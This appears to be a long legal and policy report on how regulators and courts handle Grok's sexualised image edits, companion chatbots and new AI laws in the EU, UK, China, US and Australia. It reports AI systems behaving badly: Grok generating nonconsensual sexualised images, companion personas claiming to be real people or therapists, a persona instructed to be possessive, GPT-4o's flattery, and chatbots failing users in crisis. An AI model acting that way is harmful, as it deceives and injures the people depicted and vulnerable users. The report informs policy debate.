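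X has had these duties since 2023, and the EU now has open proceedings on whether it met them for Grok. Most companion apps have too few users to qualify. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2024, less than half the number the threshold requires in the EU alone.

### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI has four months to comply (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026), so the deadline falls around the end of the year.

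Lawyers had debated whether a chatbot that writes its own answers instead of listing links is a search engine. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) argued that it is, because the law should classify services by what they do for users. The act's definition of a search engine supports this argument because it covers results "in any format".

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 120.4 million EU users was for the search feature alone, but Search Engine Journal points out that the Commission designated ChatGPT itself. Article 34 also extends to a service's "related systems". This gives the Commission a good argument for including image generation and long personal chats, though OpenAI could respond that image generation is not search. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

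On the broad reading, the rule on critical functions would matter more to OpenAI than the yearly assessment. OpenAI released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 between April and November 2026, so a yearly review could easily come after two launches. For each comparable launch in 2027, OpenAI would have to decide whether the new model critically affects the risks. It would also have to keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so regulators could later check what its tests found. Today OpenAI chooses what to include in its system cards and could stop publishing them.

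### Assessments in Britain and China

The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar rule that covers far more companies because it has no general size threshold. Before a service makes a "significant change" to its design or operation, it must assess how the change affects the risk of illegal content. A service that children are likely to use must do the same for material harmful to children. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

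The act's weak point is its scope. It covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and providers of pornography. Grok's public replies on X and Character.AI's shared characters fall into the first group. A private conversation with a single companion, where relational harm mostly develops, may fall outside all three. The pornography rules require strong age checks but exclude text-only material, so they can apply to an AI-generated nude image but not to an erotic text chat. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

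China regulates companions more directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial authorities when it launched such a service, changed it substantially, or reached either one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

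Chinese authorities issued final measures in 2026, so a provider has to take exact thresholds from that text, not the draft. The Chinese approach still differs from the European one because it focuses on the user's emotional relationship with the chatbot rather than the size of the audience. A companion app with 200,000 users would therefore need an assessment under the Chinese draft but not under the EU's Digital Services Act.

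### The EU ban on nudification systems

*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) observed in March that the Grok affair tested whether existing EU law could prevent such images. The EU then added an explicit ban to its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and has two parts.

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent has to come from the person shown, so a checkbox where the user confirms that everyone agreed, like the one OpenAI used for Sora, would not be enough. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

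Many image models could produce such material if someone removed every safeguard, so a ban on the mere capability would have outlawed most of the industry. The law instead prohibits a company from supplying a system in two situations:

- The system is intended to make the forbidden material. This covers ordinary nudification apps.
- The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

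The second situation is the relevant one for general-purpose chatbots. Both conditions must be met, so one strange output from a well-protected model does not make the model illegal.

The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A boy who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home would normally not be a deployer, so he would answer to national criminal law instead. A separate directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalize sharing manipulated intimate images without consent.

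Under the regulation's preamble, the EU ban on CSAM should also not stop red-teaming where national law recognises a defence for people acting with a legitimate right. Whether a test is legal therefore depends on each country's criminal law, and a developer with staff in three EU countries may need three legal opinions before it runs the same test. The UK has instead chosen to have ministers authorise testers.

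### How good do the safeguards have to be?

The regulation sets no maximum leak rate. Its preamble lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

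The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, wording that is open to dispute but sounds stricter than sufficiently reducing its likelihood. In the Sunburst version of OpenAI's Images 2.5, safeguards failed on 0.52% of deliberately difficult sexual prompts. A regulator could consider that close to the best available, or object that it may still mean many harmful pictures at OpenAI's scale. The law does not specify how difficult the test prompts should be or whether to count failures per prompt, per picture or per user.

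A company could meet a fixed limit of 1% by choosing easy prompts, and a limit that was ambitious in 2026 might be lax by 2028. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter whenever a developer finds a better filter, but companies can't easily predict whether they comply, and one that guesses wrong risks a very large fine. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a grading method and part of a shared test set, and keeping the rest of the set secret.

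The word "demonstrably" may turn out to be the most useful part of the regulation, because a company needs tests, dated results and a record of fixes to show that its safeguards work. The Canadian privacy commissioner has already faulted xAI for lacking such evidence. The regulation does not require companies to publish their results, though, so the public may never see the evidence that satisfies a regulator.

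Critics also worried that the ban would cover legitimate uses. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the ban in April but wanted careful drafting to prevent this. The final text partly addresses the concern. It exempts edits that do not increase exposure, such as a new background, and the preamble excludes cartoonish pictures, medical uses with consent and people who cannot be identified. But companies face no fine for blocking too much, so the exemptions will not help the lingerie seller who complained about Google's filters if Google decides that a stricter filter is cheaper than a legal dispute.

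The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks without final guidance.

### Would the ban have covered Grok's pictures?

Several facts from January 2026 would count heavily against xAI under the second test. The outcome was foreseeable because outsiders and X's own safety staff had warned about sexual images. Reuters's testing showed that it was also reproducible, and rival chatbots' refusals in that testing are good evidence of the state of the art.

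But the ban concerns intimate parts and sexual activity, and most of @Grok's public pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. The preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. The typical bikini edit that humiliated many women would therefore probably remain legal to generate under this provision, even without consent. The ban could cover the explicit material that AI Forensics found in private Grok conversations. It could also cover some of the worst public pictures, since the listed parts include exposed buttocks and breasts. The transparent bikini in the CBS News test would be harder to classify.

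The same problem affects pictures of children. The EU definition of CSAM covers sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so a degrading picture of a girl in a swimsuit can fall outside it.

A ban on every unwanted swimwear picture would also cover shops with virtual try-on tools and some satire, so lawmakers chose a narrower one. As a result, a company can comply with the ban and still allow the trend that prompted it. The Digital Services Act is more useful here because gender-based violence counts as a systemic risk under it, even when a particular picture is legal.

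### Fines and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. The difference is large:

- A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks 7%, or €700 million.
- A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million also risks 7%, or €140,000.

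The second figure would hurt a small business, but an operator who can close one site and open another may treat it as a business expense. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is probably the greater threat to such a site if they can reach its owner.

The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those inside very large platforms or search engines. Grok on X fits both descriptions. For AI inside those platforms, the Digital Services Act assessment comes first, but the AI Office can investigate afterwards. The office can demand access to a system, inspect offices and fine a company daily until it complies. National authorities supervise most other systems, including those on many independent nudification sites.

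NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten largest nudification sites still online on the ban's first afternoon. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but the count gives a baseline for measuring it in a few months.

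The European Commission first turned to the services through which people find nudification apps. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This may work faster than pursuing anonymous operators one at a time, since these companies are easier to reach and have a great deal to lose.

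### Marking pictures and disclosing that a companion is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, and companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Standard editing that does not substantially alter the input is exempt, which would cover brightening a photo but not undressing the person in it.

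The act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are interacting with an AI (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*), unless this is obvious from the context. This duty is relevant to companions such as Grok's, which claimed to be "real" when tested. A notice at the start of a conversation may do little good if the character later contradicts it.

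Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, in ways that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It has no provision specifically on emotional dependence. A regulator might use evidence such as xAI's instruction that Ani should be possessive, but it would also have to show the distorted behaviour and the likely harm.

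### The companion laws of California and New York

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. An operator must have and publish a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users in danger to crisis services. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit pictures or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

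New York's law has applied since November 2025. Its definition is narrower, covering systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. It must also tell every user, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human.

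The three-hour reminder comes too late for much of the harm that testers found, because a real user could finish one of MIRROR-Eval's 20-turn conversations in half an hour. The crisis duty is better targeted, but neither law requires a specific detection rate. A companion app could publish a sensible protocol and still refer few users in crisis to help, as the apps in that test did.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret without data on how many users needed a referral. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 might mean that detection improved, that the app grew or that more of its users were in crisis. Reviewing a random sample of conversations would give an estimate of how often users need a referral, but it would raise privacy problems.

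California's special protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so operators have little reason to find out users' ages. For example, a tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT that age, and ChatGPT repeated it back. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI then "knew" the age.

The two states also enforce their laws differently. In California, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A private lawsuit can proceed without a busy official choosing to take the case, but the family first has to discover the chatbot conversation.

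Both states went further in October 2026, when New York banned "unsafe" chatbot interactions with children and California adopted 13 child-safety bills, according to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026). Mills identifies two common requirements: companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and must show that they considered vulnerable users in the design before deployment. The second would bring American law closer to a duty before release, though how much testing is required depends on each statute's wording.

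### Australia's codes and the US removal law

Australia relies on industry codes, which companies draft and the online-safety regulator, eSafety, registers and enforces. Since March 2026, the codes have covered AI companions and other chatbots that can produce pornography or material promoting self-harm. Depending on the risk, a service has to check users' ages or keep such material away from children. The codes cover text as well as pictures, so they avoid the gap in British law for erotic chat. They don't protect lonely adults. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

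The US Take It Down Act applies after an image is published. Since May 2025, it has been a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

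Forty-eight hours is quick to remove a single image but slow during a surge, since @Grok would have posted about 320,000 more sexualised images in that time at the rate Genevieve Oh measured in January. Many of them would fall outside the act because its definition, like the EU's, requires exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct. A victim also has to find the picture before she can report it, and the act does not punish someone who makes a nude and keeps it private.

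### Do the catastrophic-risk laws apply?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known American laws on the safety of advanced AI, barely apply to these features. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, such as xAI's risk framework, and report critical incidents. It covers only catastrophic harm from a single incident involving one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

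If a companion persona contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would exceed the law's threshold of 50 but would not obviously form one incident, and encouraging suicide is not one of the listed dangers. Millions of nudified pictures would fail the test for the same reasons. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also about catastrophic harm.

SB 53 has a small indirect effect. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. That report might include a rule about sexual content, but the law does not require the developer to test that rule.

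### The argument over a duty of care

No US federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for risks to children. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Allie Maloney of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to impose a duty of care. Developers and operators would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing and running a chatbot. They would also have to evaluate its safety for minors and publish the results.

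Maloney mainly argues that companies can drop voluntary safeguards when these become inconvenient. According to the article, large AI companies kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also profit from attention, and leaked documents showed Meta training chatbots to message users first to bring them back. Even if the largest developers behave well, teenagers can move to an app with fewer safeguards, which a law would cover but a voluntary promise would not.

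The ChatGPT for Teens example is less convincing. Maloney writes that a duty of care would likely have led OpenAI to catch the weaknesses Common Sense Media found, but OpenAI already tests for self-harm and emotional reliance with its teen protections switched on. The outside testers used different prompts and a different standard for what a good reply contains, and a legal duty to test would not have specified which prompts or standard OpenAI should use.

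Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accepts that suicides among children show a need for regulation but wants narrower rules, including standards for how chatbots handle suicidal thoughts, disclosure of paid content and rules for AI that offers licensed professional services. Ambrose opposes content restrictions, mandatory time limits, bans for all minors and laws based on "nebulous" definitions of harm. By August 2026 the states had nearly 100 chatbot bills, and a company facing dozens of different definitions may spend money on lawyers instead of better tests.

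One advantage of narrow rules is that a company can know beforehand whether it complies. A broad duty may also cause over-refusal, since a developer that fears lawsuits could end every sad conversation by giving a crisis line number. That would fail a teenager who only wanted to talk about a bad day, and who may then choose an app with weaker safeguards.

But a list of specific rules only covers harms that lawmakers have thought of. A law about suicide would not cover a character that tells a teenager to ignore worried friends, or Good Rudi slipping into the adult companions' sexual role-play. Ambrose also advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but the GPT-4o update is evidence against leaving it out of legislation altogether, because no checklist of forbidden content would have caught that model's flattery.

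The bankruptcy of Character.AI shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits alone. A family that wins a case against an insolvent company may collect little, while the technology continues under another owner. This favours the pre-release evaluations and published results in Maloney's proposal over its provisions for compensating people later. Ambrose also has least reason to oppose these measures, because publishing test results bans no content, requires no identity checks and fits Ambrose's emphasis on transparency. The two would still disagree about what a company owes if it launches despite bad results.

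## What have regulators and courts done about Grok's images?

When Grok's account began posting large numbers of sexualised pictures on X, EU law already required X to assess risky new features before releasing them. The European Commission has been investigating whether X did so since January 2026. Other authorities have asked different questions about the pictures, and three Asian governments blocked Grok until its owner promised changes.

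| Authority | Main question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Did X assess and reduce Grok's risks before deployment? | Open since 26 January |
| Ofcom (UK) | Did X protect people from illegal content? | Open since 12 January, narrowed in October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Did X and xAI use people's photos lawfully? | Found violations in June |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Did X follow EU data-protection law? | Open since February, no known findings |
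| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Did X and xAI follow UK data-protection law? | Open since 3 February, no known findings |
| Paris prosecutors | Did X or its managers commit crimes? | Open, no known trial |
| California attorney general | Did xAI break state law? | Open since 14 January, no known outcome |

No authority is known to have fined X or xAI over the pictures.

### The European Commission's case

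The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names two duties X may have broken. X had to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It also had to send the Commission a separate report on any Grok function with a critical impact on those risks before deploying the function. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that the Irish media regulator is taking part in the investigation because X's EU company is based in Ireland.

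MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the decisive issue is whether the risks were foreseeable and whether X dealt with them before large-scale deployment. The Commission doesn't have to show that X intended or could have prevented every harmful picture. Foreseeability should be the easier point to show, given the warnings from X's own safety staff.

On the same day, the Commission extended an older case about X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. A Grok image does more harm if that software promotes it. The older case also led to a €120 million fine in December 2025, but over X's blue check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan to fix violations of the act in July 2026. The plan apparently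 belongs to that earlier dispute.

A decision on Grok could take years. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements in a case that opened in April 2024. If the Grok case also took 31 months to reach preliminary findings, they would come in August 2028. In the Meta findings, the Commission faults the company for failing to assess specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, which shows that it is willing to treat a gap in a risk assessment as a violation.

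### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

X's yearly reports appear to have such a gap. The law researcher Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's first three reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One of them called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item".

The third report, by X (2025), describes the service as it stood around 30 June 2025. By then @Grok had been editing photos for about two months, and users were already asking it to undress women, so timing does not explain the omission. X nevertheless reported that its risks from illegal content had not changed since the previous year.

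X's method makes this kind of mistake likely. X estimates how probable a harm is from past enforcement actions and uses user complaints to gauge how far it spreads. A new feature has neither, so X cannot identify its dangers from these figures before launch. X then multiplies the inherent risk by a score for the strength of its safeguards, so even a critical risk can receive a low tier if X rates those safeguards as strong.

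X maintains in the report that it already has the right procedures. It wrote that all products go through safety checks before deployment, that it assesses functions likely to have a critical impact, and that it enforces its rules on AI-generated content "irrespective of the source of creation". That enforcement policy is sensible for pictures people upload from elsewhere, but it only applies once a picture exists. Grok, X's sister product, was making the pictures and posting them from its own account.

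X could also argue that Grok is a separate service from another company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which the law also covers. Her conclusion is persuasive for Grok on X, where users accept X's terms, not xAI's. X may still have assessed Grok in a confidential report to the Commission. The investigation should establish whether such a report exists.

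X's 2026 risk report is only a partial improvement. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. However, the report mostly describes this as a risk from content made elsewhere, which is a strange emphasis given that @Grok itself produced the images in the January surge.

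Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification systems when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The older duty to assess risks covers the bikini edits that the ban mostly leaves out, but not small nudification sites.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its restrictions on revealing edits, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

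In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said the Online Safety Act's limited scope kept it from investigating illegal images made in the standalone Grok service. It could investigate the same images if they were made on X. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March. Its researchers would test the services using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The audit could show how Grok behaved after the January restrictions, but Ofcom is not known to have published the results.

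The latest known news is from 14 October, when Ofcom reported in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been blocked. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to focus on illegal content and X's handling of complaints about it.

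The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the October update as disclosing "new restrictions on the Grok AI chatbot". Ofcom, however, describes a flaw in X's age checks that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The update therefore doesn't show that Grok's image editor had become safer.

Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year but is not known to have published one by 5 December. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will send X a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes its final decision.

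X's early concessions probably also protected it from a court-ordered block. Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, explains in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can start the court process only while a service is still breaking its duties. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests a new power to order temporary changes in urgent cases. That power would have been useful in early January, when Ofcom could only ask X for information.

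Fines can also be hard to collect. According to the letter, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them. None of these fines concerned Grok. Most went to small foreign sites, and Griffiths expects large companies to pay more reliably because they often have British assets that Ofcom can pursue.

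### Privacy regulators and the Paris prosecutors

Data-protection law covers part of the gap that Ofcom described, because it applies whenever a company processes personal data, even if nobody shares the result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is therefore investigating xAI as well as X. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful edits.

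The Irish inquiry covers compliance with Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a company to assess the impact of a high-risk use of personal data before starting it. An assessment of photo editing should have covered what would happen when someone uploads a picture of another person. The duty has no minimum number of users, so it could apply to apps too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest rules.

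Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to finish investigating, finding on 11 June that X and xAI had used people's photos for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The commissioner cannot fine the companies under current law, so the practical effect depends largely on whether they add the further safeguards they promised and whether anyone checks that they have.

Canadian MPs amended a criminal bill to cover AI-generated images of people who are "nearly nude". They voted down a proposal to also cover images of people in sexualised or humiliating contexts, such as wearing a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises.

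The Paris investigation is criminal and covers more than Grok. Prosecutors were already examining suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and they expanded the investigation to cover Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said this would not stop the investigation.

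Prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde cited by Vergnolle. Proving this would require evidence of his intent. Musk promoted the bikini trend, and X announced record engagement during the surge, but neither fact proves a plan to raise the company's value.

### The blocks in Southeast Asia

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restricted access first and left the longer questions for later:

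- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and restored access on 1 February, after 22 days.
- Malaysia blocked it on 11 January and lifted the block on 23 January, after 12 days, when X said it had added safety measures.
- The Philippines blocked it on 16 January and lifted the block on 21 January, after five days, when xAI promised to remove specific tools.

A block gives the company an immediate reason to negotiate, since it loses users every day. Japan's government took the milder step of asking X's local subsidiary for improvements on 9 January, and had received no answer a week later. It had suggested it might follow up with non-binding advice, and Japan's AI law has no explicit penalties.

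Blocks also have serious drawbacks. They cut off everyone who uses Grok for ordinary purposes, and a government could use the same power against political speech. When British prime minister Keir Starmer said that all options were open, including a ban on X, Musk accused the government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

The three governments accepted promises quickly, and none is known to have published a test of the new safeguards before lifting its block. A test using a few dozen prompts on photos of consenting adults would have taken an afternoon. In the week after Malaysia restored access, Grok still complied with most of the prompts in Reuters' second test. Some restrictions varied by country, so this does not prove that the promises were broken in Malaysia, but it shows why a government should test the product before it lifts a block and loses leverage.

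### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. Nine days later, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to stop letting people generate sexual deepfakes. The letter was not binding, but any of them might have gone on to investigate or sue.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She had complained that people used Grok to make sexualised pictures from her photos, including one taken when she was a child. On 16 March three Tennessee teenagers sued in California. They say a Grok user secretly turned pictures of them into CSAM, and they want damages and an order stopping Grok from producing such images. Baltimore sued on 25 March, alleging violations of consumer-protection law.

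Another group of women has filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit in which a few people represent everyone with the same complaint. In July a federal judge in California found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them remain anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Otherwise they might have had to drop the case or link their real names to the pictures. In September a judge refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

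Those rulings concern procedure. No US court is known to have decided whether Grok's image editor was defectively designed or whether xAI can claim immunity under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide.

xAI can point out that the user supplies both the photo and the instruction. The plaintiffs can answer that Grok created the harmful part of the picture, so the content came at least partly from xAI. They can also direct their claims at the product's design. Vergnolle quotes an amended complaint against xAI that alleges a failure to add "industry-standard guardrails". The rival chatbots' refusals in Reuters' tests support this argument. A design claim could also help people whose pictures never appeared in public, since the product would have failed as soon as it made them.

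A newer proposed class action alleges that xAI knowingly allows Grok to create CSAM and then uses the results to train the model further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The allegations are unproven but specific enough to check against xAI's records. If the lawsuits proceed, the plaintiffs could obtain internal documents that might finally show how xAI tested the editor before release.

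xAI has meanwhile gone to court itself. In July it sued a user over abuse images made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The suit fits Musk's view that users are responsible for what they make. Even if xAI wins, though, a court could still find that the company shares the blame.

xAI tried to block a Minnesota law that bans apps and websites from letting people generate non-consensual sexualised images. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 1 August and carries fines of $500,000. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is too broad and reaches beyond nudification apps, but also reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent.

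On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, even though the Trump administration's Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Minnesota can therefore enforce it for now. xAI may still win its challenge, because a refusal of urgent relief usually leaves a law's validity undecided.

In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI on 3 June for misuse of private information after people used Grok to make fake sexualised images of her. That claim does not depend on Section 230, so the High Court could address the company's responsibility before an American court does.

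### Pressure on Apple and Google

Apple and Google could have acted without waiting for a regulator, because most people install Grok and X through their app stores. In January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked them to remove both apps. On 15 January, a coalition called Get Grok Gone delivered similar letters. It argued that Apple and Google were profiting from material their own rules forbid, and that xAI's restrictions did not go far enough.

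Neither company is known to have removed the apps, even though the free Grok app still failed CBS News' test in late January.

The app stores could have targeted the separate Grok app, which Ofcom could not do. A warning with a deadline would probably have been better than immediate removal, because X also carries news and ordinary conversation. Removal would have left both websites working and the app installed on phones that already had it. It could still have hurt xAI commercially, particularly if Apple and Google had acted together. But it would have concentrated a great deal of power in two companies, one of which sells a competing chatbot.

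### Did the pressure change the product?

Grok's restrictions followed the first official actions within days, but so much happened at once that it is hard to identify the cause.

| Date in January 2026 | Government or regulator | X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom contacts X | – |
| 9 | Starmer raises a possible ban; Japan asks for improvements | X limits @Grok's images to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | – |
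| 12 | Ofcom opens its investigation | – |
| 14 | California opens its investigation | X announces a block on revealing edits |
| 16–21 | The Philippines blocks Grok, then lifts the block | xAI promises to remove specific tools |
| 23 | 35 attorneys general write to xAI | – |
| 26 | The European Commission opens its case | – |

Revealing pictures from @Grok had already become much rarer by 13–14 January, so the Philippine block, the attorneys general's letter and the Commission's formal case came too late to have caused the drop. California's investigation probably came too late as well. The first two blocks and Ofcom's inquiry came early enough to have contributed, but so did the worldwide press coverage and victims' complaints.

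The design of X's restrictions is the best evidence that legal pressure mattered. One of the blocks announced on 14 January applied only in countries where such images are illegal. xAI would have had little reason to make the block depend on national law if it had been responding only to victims or bad publicity. But reporters were soon able to make such images in the UK anyway, so the block was not effective.

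Ofcom's discovery of a fault in age checks is the clearest case of cause and effect, because Ofcom says X made the change in response to its concerns. However, that fault was not the reason for the investigation. In the Philippines, the end of the block was directly connected to xAI's promise to remove tools, but the promise does not prove that xAI removed them.

Later changes are harder to attribute. xAI's explicit ban on nudifying real people came two weeks after Minnesota's law took effect, two months after the Canadian findings and less than four months before the EU's ban. Any or all of these could have prompted the new wording.

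xAI's internal records could settle much of this. They should show when engineers changed each filter, who asked for the change and what tests they ran afterwards. The Commission ordered X to preserve its Grok records through the end of 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *EU orders X to preserve Grok AI records through 2026*. With the investigation still open in December, the Commission would be wise to extend that order.

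## What have regulators and courts done about companion chatbots?

Cases about companion chatbots depend on private conversations, which some families found only after a child's death. No US court is known to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide. The best-known ruling came early in a case against Character.AI that later settled.

### The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

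Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her allegations that he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had designed its app to manipulate users like him with disturbingly realistic experiences. Google was a defendant partly because the founders had first developed the technology there. Legal Newsline reports that Google later signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI.

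The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical reading by a law professor, goes through her decision claim by claim:

| Claim | Garcia's argument | Ruling |
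|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The app lacked age checks and ways to report harm | May continue, but only over the app's design |
| Negligence | The companies released an app with foreseeable dangers | May continue |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers | May continue |
| Deceptive practices | Characters claimed to be real people or therapists | May continue |
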